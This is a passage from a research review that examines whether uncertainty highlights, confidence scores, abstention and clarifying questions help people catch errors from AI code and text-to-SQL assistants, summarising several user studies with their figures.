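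The highlights seem to have led people to edit more of the highlighted code and no less of the rest. Editing less of the rest would have been a problem wherever the highlights missed an error. In the edit-model condition, 87.1% of tokens without highlights survived, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in the plain version. The second figure includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have highlighted, so the two aren't directly comparable. The published averages imply that the edit model highlighted about 23% of tokens, and that the other 77% survived about 87% of the time in both conditions. This estimate assumes a similar mix of exercises in each condition, which was roughly the case. Survival rates don't measure how carefully people read the lines they left alone.

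### A signal that no product has

The edit model had a large advantage over anything an assistant could use in practice, because six people had already corrected each completion. Vasconcelos and colleagues call it a best case. The experiment therefore tested nearly ideal highlights, and even those were only moderately useful. Participants kept a third of the highlighted tokens, their code passed only half of the unit tests, and they rated the highlights neutral on average.

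A product would need a general edit model that can predict edits to code nobody has corrected yet. The researchers suggest training it on the records that companies such as GitHub already keep of how programmers change the completions they accept. Those records include many style changes unrelated to bugs and, more seriously, omit every bug that programmers fail to notice. A model trained on them would learn to highlight the errors that people already catch and would miss the best-hidden ones. The trained predictor of Gros and Devanbu avoids this problem by learning from tests and repairs, but it lost much of its lead when applied to unfamiliar code.

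The participants' task also differed from ordinary review. Every completion was wrong, and the unit tests showed this within seconds, so the highlights only had to help people find the error. A programmer without tests first has to decide whether anything is wrong, and this experiment provides very little evidence about that decision. It also can't provide a false alarm rate for whole programs, because none of the completions were correct.

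Many of the errors were also easy to detect without the highlights. Python won't run a program with a stray `end` in it, and it reports the line where parsing failed. One participant liked the edit model's highlights partly because the study's editor gave such poor feedback about errors. A normal editor underlines mistakes like these automatically, so some of the edit model's advantage might disappear there.

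Codex's mistakes are also dated. A current model would rarely answer a Python exercise in Ruby, and its errors are more likely to be in the logic of a much longer program. Highlights could help more with such errors because they are harder for programmers to find, but they would also be harder for an edit model to predict. Experience made a large difference even on these short exercises. Across all three displays, participants with more than five years of Python experience passed 51.5% of the tests, while those with less than a year passed 8.3%, although only four people were in the second group. The less experienced participants also had more trouble deciding what to do about a highlight.

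### The edge case nobody highlighted

Results from the Base 7 exercise hint slightly at overreliance. Someone who deleted the highlighted 0, saw the tests pass and submitted the program would have missed the remaining edge case. Three of the nine people with the edit model missed it, compared with three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights.

Participants who submitted an incomplete fix did so sooner with the edit model's highlights (6.8 minutes on average) than with low-probability highlights (9.1 minutes) or no highlights (7.5 minutes). Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the edit model's highlighting, but they call the analysis exploratory and inconclusive.

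That caution is right. The comparison rests on eight people, and one more or one fewer mistake in any group would change the result. The rate was almost as high with low-probability highlights, which didn't mark the 0. A good highlight should also make people faster, including those who go on to miss something else. Everyone who made the mistake had just seen all the unit tests pass, which is a much stronger reason to stop than the absence of a highlight.

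The interviews give better grounds for concern. Several participants said they assumed code without highlights was correct. "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," said one. This assumption leads to omission errors, and in Base 7 the missing case had no token to highlight. The researchers suggest marking places where code may be missing with a note in the margin, as editors already do for other purposes. They also warn that highlights might only shift the automation bias, so that people trust the highlights too much instead of the code.

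### Shades, not percentages

After the exercises, the researchers showed participants pictures of other possible displays. Participants disliked a single score for the whole completion. Comparing 80% and 90%, one person said, "I don't feel too much difference". Another pointed out that anything below 100% still had to be debugged. A third expected that a low score would make him throw the code away and write his own, which would waste any good parts.

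Almost all participants disliked exact percentages on individual tokens. They had no context for the numbers and no time to work out what they meant, and one called the idea "horrible". Several liked darker and lighter shades, which would show them where to look first in a long program. Some suggested highlighting whole lines or blocks, as a compromise between one score for the whole program and a mark on every uncertain token.

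Participants in this study saw little use in a menu of alternatives for a single token, because typing the fix themselves was quicker. They were more interested in alternatives for a whole line or block. This may not contradict the earlier interviews, where engineers had asked to see what else the model might have written. In the study by Weisz and colleagues, the alternatives that exposed the loop error were also different ways of writing the loop, so the apparent disagreement may only be about how much code each alternative should cover.

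Many participants also wanted to know why a token was doubtful. One said that even with the edit model, he couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or rewrite the line. Others asked for a slider to control how much the tool highlights. When the model was very uncertain, people preferred no suggestion to one covered in highlights. Participants were reacting to pictures, and nobody tested whether the designs they preferred lead to fewer errors.

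### After Codex

A non-exhaustive search found no direct replications of this experiment. In the closest newer study, *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of the same name to address some of the same problems. HiLDe first scores each token by the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy. A second model then reads the alternatives to that token and judges whether any of them would change what the program does. If the alternatives only rename a variable, the score drops and the highlight disappears. Clicking a highlighted token opens a list of alternatives, each with a short explanation.

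In the test, 18 people, mostly students, each did two programming tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. Both assistants used the same code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers chose tasks that tend to produce insecure code, but they didn't tell participants to think about security. Programs written with HiLDe had 31% fewer vulnerabilities on average (2.67 versus 3.89, p = 0.01). Participants took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe (76 seconds versus 36).

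In one session, a highlight led a participant to replace `scanf`, a C function for reading input that can overrun the memory set aside for it. When he saw the highlight, he guessed that a safer option might exist and opened the list of alternatives. He read there that `fgets` limits how much it reads, so he switched to it.

The HiLDe study can't show how much the highlights contributed, because HiLDe added highlights, alternatives and explanations together. Of the deliberate security fixes that people made with it, 91% came from choosing an item on a list of alternatives. For storing passwords, the ordinary assistant suggested only an insecure method, while HiLDe's lists included secure ones. People might have done nearly as well with the lists but no highlights, and highlights alone might have helped no more than the low-probability display in the Codex experiment.

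HiLDe's lists of alternatives may also have limits. In a task about restricting access to a folder, participants using HiLDe often picked an alternative that closed one security hole, but none of them closed a second, which involved links to files outside the folder. The only person who fixed the problem completely used the ordinary assistant and looked up the documentation.

Highlights can also show which code an AI's comments refer to, without expressing uncertainty. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people reviewed code changes with advice from GPT-4o. Trust was highest when the tool highlighted the relevant code and added detailed explanations, but agreement with the advice was highest, at 89%, when people saw the comments without these additions. The study did not test whether either version helped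 people judge uncertain code.

The best evidence from a larger test of highlights based on generation probability comes from outside programming. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw each word shaded by its generation probability, with darker red for less likely words. This group agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no shading, but their own answers were no more accurate (64.8% compared with 65.7%). Medical answers aren't code, and participants could search the web but not run unit tests. Still, this study included correct answers as well as wrong ones, which the Codex experiment did not. The highlights again didn't help, as people who saw them were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

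## Does a confidence score help people spot wrong database answers?

We don't know yet whether a confidence score helps people spot wrong database answers. Testing this would require showing the score to some people and not others, and a non-exhaustive search found no such study for database assistants. In the closest study, *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (Rai, Weiland and colleagues, 2024), all 97 students saw a score while judging answers from a text-to-SQL model. They caught about half of the wrong answers, and adding explanations to the score barely changed that.

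The question matters most for people who can't read SQL. A programmer who doubts an answer can check the query, but other people may have only the answer itself, a number or a list of names, and a label such as "97% confident" to judge it by.

### A question, a result and a score

Rai and colleagues recruited undergraduates with no programming background through a psychology department and gave them course credit. Of the 115 who signed up, 97 finished.

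The answers came from T5-base, a small open model that the team trained for text-to-SQL. It correctly answered 57.9% of the evaluation questions in the Spider collection. The researchers considered this mediocre accuracy useful because it gave them plenty of right and wrong answers to show people. They drew 30 questions at random, of which the model had answered 17 correctly and 13 incorrectly.

For each question, participants saw the result of running the model's query on the full database, but not the query itself. They could click a button to see the database's tables, columns and a few sample rows. Participants then said whether they thought the answer was correct, and a pop-up immediately showed whether it was. Everyone had practised on ten other questions in the same format.

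One question asked for the name of the airport with the code "AKO". If the result is an airport name, participants can see that it is the right kind of answer. But they can't tell from the result alone whether it is the right airport, unless that airport is among the sample rows.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- The score-only group (30 people) saw a confidence score for the whole query.
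- The question-words group (32 people) saw the score and the question with its most influential words highlighted. In the airport example, these were "name", "airport", "code" and "AKO".
- The step-by-step group (35 people) saw the score and an account of the query in plain English: take all the records in the airports table, keep those with the code "AKO", and return the name. Steps also had their own scores and highlighted words.

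### Why nearly every answer scored above 95%

The confidence score was the plain average of the token probabilities:

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens in the query, and each c is the generation probability of one token.

As in the earlier ten-token example, an average hides doubt about a single token. Suppose a query has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.999 but gives only 0.40 to a column name, which is wrong. The score is 96.9%, compared with 99.9% if the model had also given the column name 0.999.

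Nearly all scores in the study were above 95%, and Rai and colleagues found the model overconfident whether its answers were right or wrong. Calibrated scores for these 30 questions would have averaged about 57%. To use the scores, participants had to work out for themselves that 97% was low for this model. Some later mentioned wrong answers that were "99.99% certain".

### Half the wrong answers got through

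The results by group were:

| What the group saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 49.48% | 31.18% | 60.44% |
| Score and question words | 48.55% | 31.44% | 59.89% |
| Score and step-by-step explanation | 45.27% | 27.23% | 60.85% |

Total accuracy is the share of the 30 answers that a person judged correctly. The model was right on 17 of them, so someone who accepted every answer without looking would have scored 56.7%. The average participant, who read and thought about the answers, judged only about one more correctly.

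People clearly didn't take the score at face value, or they would have accepted almost every answer. The score-only group rejected 39% of them, but wasn't very good at choosing which to reject. On average, its members accepted between six and seven of the 13 wrong answers and rejected about five of the 17 right ones.

On average, people with step-by-step explanations accepted 0.7 more right answers than the score-only group, and 0.5 more wrong ones. These differences nearly cancel out in total accuracy, but an office that acts on the answers may care much more about the extra wrong ones.

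### Better judgment, or just more acceptance?

Signal detection theory, introduced earlier, can measure how well each group told right answers from wrong ones. The calculation below is this report's own, based on the group averages in the table.

The usual model assumes that each answer makes a person more or less suspicious, and that the person rejects the answer if the suspicion passes some personal limit. Suspicion about right answers follows one bell curve, and suspicion about wrong answers follows another of the same width. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

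d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

For the step-by-step group, z(45.27%) is −0.12 and z(27.23%) is −0.61, so d′ is 0.49. The score-only group had a d′ of 0.48 and the question-words group 0.45. All three are low. With a d′ of 0.48, a person shown one right and one wrong answer would be more suspicious of the wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

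So the groups hardly differed in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. They differed more in how many answers they accepted, with 65% in the step-by-step group and 61% in each of the other two. The step-by-step explanation, which was the fullest, seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers. Rai and colleagues suggest that the extra detail was persuasive, or that it was too much for people without a technical background to take in.

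I would not lean hard on that difference, though.

The gap is about four points, with a margin of error of about four points even if every judgment is treated as independent. The margin on each d′ is roughly 0.17 either way, so the study could also have missed a modest real difference in judgment. A d′ computed from group averages is usually a little lower than the average of individual values, because some people are stricter than others.

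A low d′ also limits accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a person with a d′ of 0.48 can't score above about 61% on these 30 questions, however strict or lenient they are. The participants were already close to that, so they needed better evidence about each answer. Warning them to be more careful or urging them to trust the model more would have improved their accuracy by almost nothing.

The step-by-step group did best on the two middle levels of difficulty but much worse than the others on the "extra hard" level. The same shift towards acceptance may explain the poor result. The model made more errors on the extra hard questions, so a group that accepts more answers will do worse on them even if its judgment is just as good. There were also only three of these questions.

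### Twice the time for the same accuracy

Participants spent an average of 17.2 seconds on each question with the score alone, 18.0 seconds with question words and 36.1 seconds with step-by-step explanations. Over 30 questions, the score-only group spent about 9 minutes and the step-by-step group about 18 minutes, but their total accuracy was nearly the same.

Longer viewing was associated with more accurate judgments in the two groups that saw explanations, but with less accurate judgments in the group that saw only a confidence score. Rai and colleagues think that people who had only a score invented their own slow and unreliable ways of judging the answers. People may also have spent longer on answers they couldn't make sense of, and the score didn't give them a way to decide whether those answers were right. Participants chose how long to look, so the study can't show that making people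 look longer would help.

During the session, the score-only and step-by-step groups also got faster and less accurate, while the question-words group got slower and more accurate. Rai and colleagues see this as a main reason to prefer the middle amount of explanation.

That conclusion seems too strong. The question-words group had the lowest total accuracy of the three, so if its trend line rose while the others fell, it must have started with lower accuracy. Each point on these lines averages only about 30 yes-or-no judgments. By a rough calculation, chance alone could make a line through 30 such points rise or fall by ten percentage points over the session.

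The decline in the score-only group is still discouraging. These participants found out whether the model was right after each of their 40 answers, counting practice questions, but showed no sign of learning to use the score.

### Trust fell, as it probably should have

Before and after the session, participants rated 12 statements about the system, such as "I am wary of the system", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average beforehand was 4.49, with higher numbers meaning more trust. Trust fell in all three groups, but least in the question-words group.

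Rai and colleagues treat that group's smaller drop in trust as a good result. But participants had just learned from a series of pop-ups that the system was wrong on 13 of 30 questions, while nearly always showing a score above 95%. Trusting it less was reasonable, so it is unclear why the smallest drop in trust should indicate the best display. One member of that group wrote, "The AI was often wrong but still convincing, which is concerning".

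Participants' general tendency to trust machines made no clear difference to their accuracy either. The 14 most trusting and the 14 least trusting did not differ significantly from each other or from everyone else.

### No group without a score

The biggest limit of the study is that every group saw the confidence score. The design works for comparing amounts of explanation, which is what Rai and colleagues wanted to do. But without a fourth group that saw only the question, the database view and the result, the study can't show whether the score helped people catch wrong answers, made them worse at it or made no difference.

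The study also tested only one kind of score, and a poor one. Labels that ranged from 20% to 95% and tracked errors well might have worked much better. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found that other ways of scoring SQL rank right queries above wrong ones fairly well, but they didn't show users those scores.

The task differed from ordinary work in ways that could push the results in either direction. The students got a pop-up with the truth after each answer, which real users don't get. But real users usually know something about their own data. A school administrator who asks how many pupils enrolled this year will notice if the answer is 12. The students didn't know the databases and had no personal use for the answers.

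Finally, T5-base is far weaker than the models of 2026. It got 57.9% on the Spider collection. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5.1 got 92.6% on the same collection, with another model grading the answers. *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the best general models in the mid-80s on the harder BIRD collection. It also describes a specially trained model that reached 92.97% on a corrected set of BIRD questions, just above the human benchmark of 92.96%.

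When a model makes fewer errors, people raise more false alarms, just as automatic warnings do. At the score-only group's rates, people judging 1,000 answers from a model that is right 92.6% of the time would catch 37 of the 74 wrong answers and reject 289 right ones. In practice they would probably learn to accept more. But if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, people who can only tell right answers from wrong ones this well (d′ = 0.48) couldn't do noticeably better than accepting everything. A display would be worth having on a model this accurate only if it helped people tell right from wrong much better than any of the three groups did.

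### Near misses

*Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems*, an earlier master's thesis by Koops (2022), includes the control group that Rai and colleagues lack, but it tested a different display. Its query tool used matching colours to link parts of the question to columns in the answer, and only half of the participants saw the colours. The colours improved performance only for queries that returned several columns without counting or averaging anything. This makes some sense, because colours can show which column a word refers to but not whether a total includes the right rows.

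Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 tasks to 20 people who knew SQL. Half used an assistant based on GPT-4o, and the other half wrote their own queries. The assistant showed its SQL and let people edit it, but it had no confidence score. People who used it were 31% faster but got 46% of the tasks right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the assistant kept timing out.

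The assistant's users checked the SQL on nearly every task and still missed many wrong answers, so being able to read a query doesn't guarantee that a person will catch the error. In both groups, people who sounded satisfied during a task were not detectably more likely to have got it right. A person's own confidence can therefore be as poor a guide as the model's. Ipeirotis and Zheng do not establish how often users catch a query that runs normally but is wrong, whether showing the SQL helps them do so, or how people who can't read SQL would manage.

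Newer tools try to make the score more specific. Mazumder, Desai and colleagues (2026) argue in *AtomSQL* that users can't tell from one score for a whole query which part to doubt. Their example is the request "Show two older students who have two pets". Two of three models write a query for students with exactly two pets, while the third writes one for students with at least two. AtomSQL gives each part of the query a score based on how many models agree on it, highlights the uncertain parts and lets the user choose between the alternatives.

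A user who wants exactly two pets can settle that point without knowing much SQL, but couldn't do so from a label of "97%". Separate scores don't guarantee better judgment, though. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the step-by-step group also saw a score for individual steps and caught slightly fewer wrong answers than the other groups. Agreement between models may be a better signal than one overconfident model's probabilities, but Mazumder and colleagues only demonstrate their tool and don't test whether it helps people catch errors.

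## What happens when the assistant declines to answer or asks a question?

An assistant that declines to answer spares people some wrong answers, but when it decides using the confidence scores tested so far, it also withholds many right ones. Asking a question loses fewer right answers and can give the model information it lacks. The best evidence that a question helps people stop wrong output comes from one small study of a calendar assistant. Tests of coding assistants that ask questions have often used a language model in place of the person.

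### Where to put the threshold

If the assistant declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, raising that threshold blocks more wrong answers but also more right ones. No threshold can block every wrong answer and keep every right one unless the confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

Venkat and Anjali, who founded and work for Numberz.ai, measured this trade-off for a score designed for the company's commercial product, which answers questions about an organisation's records. The system shows the answer if the score is at least 0.80, adds a warning if it is between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds the answer if it is below 0.60. The designers had chosen these thresholds by judgment and had never measured how well they worked. The study tested a version of the score that was written from the design documents and differs in places from the product's code.

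GPT-5.1 answered the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set five times each. The system would show the first answer and use the other four only to check for agreement. GPT-5.4 graded the answers against reference queries. It gave a clear grade to 1,515 of them and marked 72.9% right.

The score's AUROC was 0.624, which is weak. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers (about 179) and 35.7% of the right ones (about 394), so 69% of the withheld answers were right. Withholding the same number at random would have done almost as well, since 73% of all the answers were right.

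### How good answers got a bad score

The score combined several checks. Some tested the query, for example whether its tables existed and its joins made sense. Others tested whether the written answer used figures that the database had returned, covered every part of the question and avoided unsupported claims. The last check measured agreement among the five answers.

Nearly all the useful information came from agreement, the share of the five runs that returned the same result as the shown answer. Agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.721. But one part of the score was the lower of an agreement number and a checklist number, and the checklist number dropped to zero if a judge model found any unsupported claim. An answer could therefore get a zero for this part even if all five runs agreed. An unsupported claim also capped the whole score at 0.59, just below the threshold for showing the answer.

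Most of these claims were in the commentary around the answer. The product's prompt instructed the model to add comparisons and interpretation, and it added remarks such as "Super Strength appears frequently in the dataset", based on a single count. Answers with this kind of claim were right 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than average. The checklist found real faults in the writing, but they were a poor guide to whether the answer itself was right.

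When Venkat and Anjali planted errors in correct answers, the score withheld every answer with a made-up table or a wrong number. But it withheld fewer than half of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced by itself, a problem that a test using only those two kinds of planted error would have missed.

### A simpler rule on new questions

Venkat and Anjali then wrote a rule based mainly on agreement. The system shows an answer if at least four of the five runs agree, adds a warning if three do, and otherwise withholds it. The other checks can still downgrade this decision. Venkat and Anjali fixed the rule, its thresholds and their hypotheses before generating any answers to the Spider questions they would test it on.

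On Spider, AUROC rose from 0.566 with the original score to 0.725 with the new rule, and the share of correct answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%. Part of that drop occurred because the new rule withheld fewer answers overall, including wrong ones, whose withheld share fell from 54.8% to 35.6%.

The counts below show what each rule costs. The BIRD counts are calculated from the published percentages.

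| Questions | Rule | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers lost per wrong one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Original score | 394 | 179 | 2.2 |
| BIRD | Agreement alone | 70 | 135 | 0.5 |
| Spider | Original score | 446 | 40 | 11.2 |
| Spider | New rule | 80 | 26 | 3.1 |
| Spider | Agreement alone | 34 | 26 | 1.3 |

The last column shows how much more harm showing a wrong answer must do than withholding a right one for a rule to be worth using. On Spider, the new rule is worth using only if the harm is at least three times as great. Using agreement alone stopped just as many wrong answers there and withheld fewer than half as many right ones, so the extra checks did not help. The values in the last column are higher on Spider largely because GPT-5.1 made few errors there, which left few wrong answers to stop.

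Under the new rule, 47 of the 73 wrong answers on Spider would still have reached the user, 31 of them without a warning.

The failure of the original score is easy to believe because the company's own staff reported it. The improvement is less certain, because a model graded the answers and people checked only ten of them. The test also had fewer than the 100 wrong answers that the researchers had decided in advance would be adequate. Partway through the project, they had to rebuild the software that generated the answers, although the rule stayed the same.

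### When the advice goes missing

Counts like these leave out what people do after the assistant declines. Researchers often assume that a person then decides as well as someone who never had an assistant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

Each clinician read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For every patient, they decided whether to treat each of three conditions, which could occur in any combination: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only some. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the predictions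 likely to do harm.

To choose what to withhold, the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses. They withheld every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to make the mechanism less perfect. The results for the decisions affected were:

| What the clinician saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The harmful predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
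| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI deferred instead of showing bad predictions, the rise in unneeded treatments disappeared, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they did with no AI. They did not miss noticeably more than clinicians who saw the bad predictions, so deferring was still better than showing them. Overall accuracy was 55% with deferral and 62% with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

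Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although everyone in that group had first ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. The extra misses came mostly from clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but the group that had used one was also older and included more physicians, so experience with the tool may not be the reason.

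These results apply best to tools that give only part of their output. Suppose an assistant reviews a change to three functions, comments on two and says it can't assess the third. A programmer might take the lack of comments on the third as a weak sign that it's correct, much as participants in the Codex experiment assumed that code without highlights was correct.

The findings from clinicians carry over less well to a database assistant that withholds a whole answer. The clinicians had the patient's records and the training to decide for themselves, while a manager who can't write SQL must wait, ask an analyst or guess. Jabbour and colleagues also cite a conservation experiment in which the AI either showed its whole output or withheld it all, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong advice in that experiment.

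Real confidence scores would also be worse than this mechanism at identifying wrong answers to withhold. About 89% of the predictions withheld from clinicians were wrong, compared with 31% of the answers withheld using the original Numberz.ai score on BIRD.

### Asking about one table or column

An assistant can instead stop at the doubtful point and ask about it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, built a system that does this before it writes any SQL. They trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to first list the tables and columns the query will need. Mistakes in this list are a common cause of wrong queries.

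Token probabilities could not reveal the mistakes, because the trained model gave nearly every token a probability close to 1, right or wrong. The team used the model's hidden states instead, in five steps:

1. They ran the model on questions with known answers and compared its list with the correct one, token by token. The first token that differed marked a wrong turn.
2. They put in the correct token and let the model continue, to find any later wrong turns. More than 90% of the faulty lists had only one or two.
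3. For each layer of the model, they trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the current token was a wrong turn. They kept the five best.
4. They set the classifiers' thresholds with a method called conformal prediction, which comes with a statistical guarantee.
5. When the combined classifiers flag a token, the system works out which table or column it belongs to and asks the user whether that item is relevant. If it isn't, the user names the right one and the model carries on from there.

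Conformal prediction checks how wrong a classifier tends to be on examples it hasn't seen. Suppose the team sets aside 99 tokens and wants an error rate of at most 10%. For each token, they note the probability that the classifier gave to the false label, and they take the 90th smallest of these numbers, say 0.70. For a new token, they count any label with a probability of at least 0.30 as plausible. The true label will be among the plausible ones at least 90% of the time. The system then combines the five classifiers, which weakens the guarantee from 90% to 80%, and flags a token if "wrong turn" is still plausible.

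This guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the ones set aside, which may not hold for an unfamiliar database. It is also an average over all tokens, most of which are fine, so it does not ensure catching 80% of the tokens where the model goes wrong, although the share caught in the team's tests stayed above that target. It covers only the choice of tables and columns, so the query built from them can still be wrong.

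Without abstention, the model listed exactly the right tables for 79.7% of BIRD questions. With abstention, it declined to answer 32% of questions and listed the right tables for 98.9% of the rest. About two in five of the refusals were unnecessary, because the model would have listed the right tables.

Asking the user recovers most of these losses if the user answers accurately. The system then got the tables right for 96.9% of questions and the columns for 96.0%. Its final queries were correct 64.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% for an earlier method using the same model. A user who answered all of the system's questions correctly would therefore still have received a wrong query about a third of the time. Even with a perfect list of tables and columns, only 66.2% of queries were correct.

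### Can people answer the questions?

Chen and colleagues tested this with 20 students, ten who had never used SQL and ten who knew it well. The students saw a question about a database and had to say whether a given table or column was relevant to it. The 100 questions came from BIRD and ranged from simple to challenging.

When beginners answered, the system identified the right tables 96.2% of the time and the right columns 93.3% of the time. When experts answered, the figures were 98.3% and 95.8%. Both groups did well on simple and moderate questions. On challenging questions, the beginners' column accuracy fell to 89%, while the experts' stayed high.

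The drop occurred because the system showed the database's structure as SQL definitions, which beginners struggle to read, and because the harder databases had many columns with cryptic names. For example, a student might not know that "T-BIL" holds the total bilirubin level in a blood test. Plain descriptions of the columns might prevent much of the drop.

The study shows that people can answer this kind of question. It doesn't show that they catch wrong SQL, because nobody had to accept or reject a finished query. The study also had no group that worked without the questions.

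### "Did you mean...?"

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, came closer to measuring whether people catch errors. They worked with a calendar assistant, where a model turns requests into small programs rather than SQL. The confidence score is the lowest token probability in the program. When this score is low, a second model translates the program back into plain English, and the assistant runs the program only if the user confirms that the translation matches the request.

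The researchers chose 100 low-confidence programs, of which 67 were wrong. Eight crowd workers took part, with three judging each paraphrase and the majority deciding. They rejected 30 of the 67 wrong programs (45%) and 2 of the 33 correct ones (6%).

On the same programs, a plain threshold stopped 51 of the 67 wrong ones but also 17 of the 33 right ones. Asking people instead meant that nearly all the right programs were accepted, but so were more than half of the wrong ones.

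The workers were much better at telling correct output from incorrect output (d′ of about 1.4) than the students in the study by Rai and colleagues (about 0.5), who judged database results with a confidence score beside them. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and a majority vote of three is steadier than one person's judgment. The workers' d′ is also uncertain because they rejected only two correct programs. Still, unlike a percentage, a paraphrase describes what the program does.

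Many errors got through because the paraphrase could hide them. Two programs that differ in a small but important way can be paraphrased as sentences with the same meaning, and the paraphrasing model can also make mistakes. In some cases, feeding the accepted paraphrase back into the first model helped, perhaps because the paraphrase had removed typos and odd wording. Doing this for every accepted paraphrase cut the number of wrong programs run from 37 to 28.

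Giving people more options did not help much. In a second test, workers chose from paraphrases of different candidate programs. Across 93 requests, their choices corrected five wrong programs and broke four right ones. The workers were judging other people's requests, and someone choosing for their own request might do better.

### Choices the model makes silently

Both systems ask only when a model seems unsure, but a model can choose one reading of an ambiguous question without any sign of doubt. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of "the average rental price per day". Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging their daily prices ($3 and $1) gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. Both readings are reasonable, and someone who sees only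 "$2.00" has no reason to suspect that the model chose between them.

Xu and colleagues built 204 tests around choices of this kind. Each test had one open request that could be read two ways and two specific requests, one spelling out each reading. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They prompted the models to state any important assumption and to give SQL for other readings that the request supported.

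All four models could usually compute either reading when asked for it. When the request didn't specify a reading, they returned both in only 15% to 58% of the tests where they could compute both, depending on the model. They mentioned that there was a choice in 38% to 70% of all tests.

Agreement between samples rarely exposes these choices. When the researchers drew five queries per request for 55 of the tests, no model produced both readings in more than 14 of those tests. A score based on agreement would therefore often be high, and the assistant would neither abstain nor ask. Venkat and Anjali left out answers to questions that their grading model labeled ambiguous, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of error.

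Different readings of a question can give very different answers. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55.

Commercial products handle ambiguous questions differently, according to their documentation. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when the people who set it up have instructed it to. When either product answers, it uses one interpretation of the question and states which one.

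Xu and colleagues propose answering every possible reading of a request instead. A first call to the model lists the readings, separate calls answer each one, and the user sees the first result with the others as alternatives. In a simulated conversation, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated user always recognised the intended reading, but real people may not. In the calendar study, workers choosing between paraphrases often couldn't tell similar options apart.

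### Confirming every question

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, argues for a stricter design that needs no confidence score. A language model may help interpret the user's question, but it never writes the query that produces the figure. The argument draws on an assistant for sales staff whose development Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024.

That assistant could answer only questions that fitted one of a few thousand templates. It asked for missing details, restated the full question and waited for the user to agree. Ordinary code then built the query in a fixed way. If no template fitted, the assistant declined and suggested similar questions it could answer.

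Wu's best example is a request for sales across two overlapping classes of store. Adding the two totals counts some stores twice, and a language model might do so without warning. The template system could not express the request, so it prompted the user to pick one class at a time.

Wu recommends the design only if users can't check the query, their questions follow a few recurring patterns, and a wrong figure does more harm than a refusal. An analyst who reads SQL would be better off with a model that writes it freely. The confirmation step can also miss errors, because people may agree without reading carefully, and a mistake in a template produces wrong figures that nobody notices.

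The report gives no performance figures, and the team never counted how often the assistant answered, asked or declined. By the end of the project, the team was moving to a system in which a language model looked up names and dates and then wrote the SQL. The argument for refusing is sound where all three conditions hold, but the case study can't show how many useful answers the refusals prevented.

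### Coding assistants that ask first

Clarifying questions in coding started from the same idea as agreement scores. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ClarifyGPT, a system that writes several solutions to a request and treats differences between them as a sign that the request is ambiguous. Its questions raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of basic Python problems from 71% to 81%. The survey also reports that code models of that period answered more than 63% of ambiguous requests without asking a question.

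*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes an assistant that uses one small model to detect vague requests and another to write questions about them. Ten undergraduates compared its final answers with those of an assistant that never asked questions. They rated the first assistant's answers as more precise and focused in 82% of cases and as more correct in 66%.

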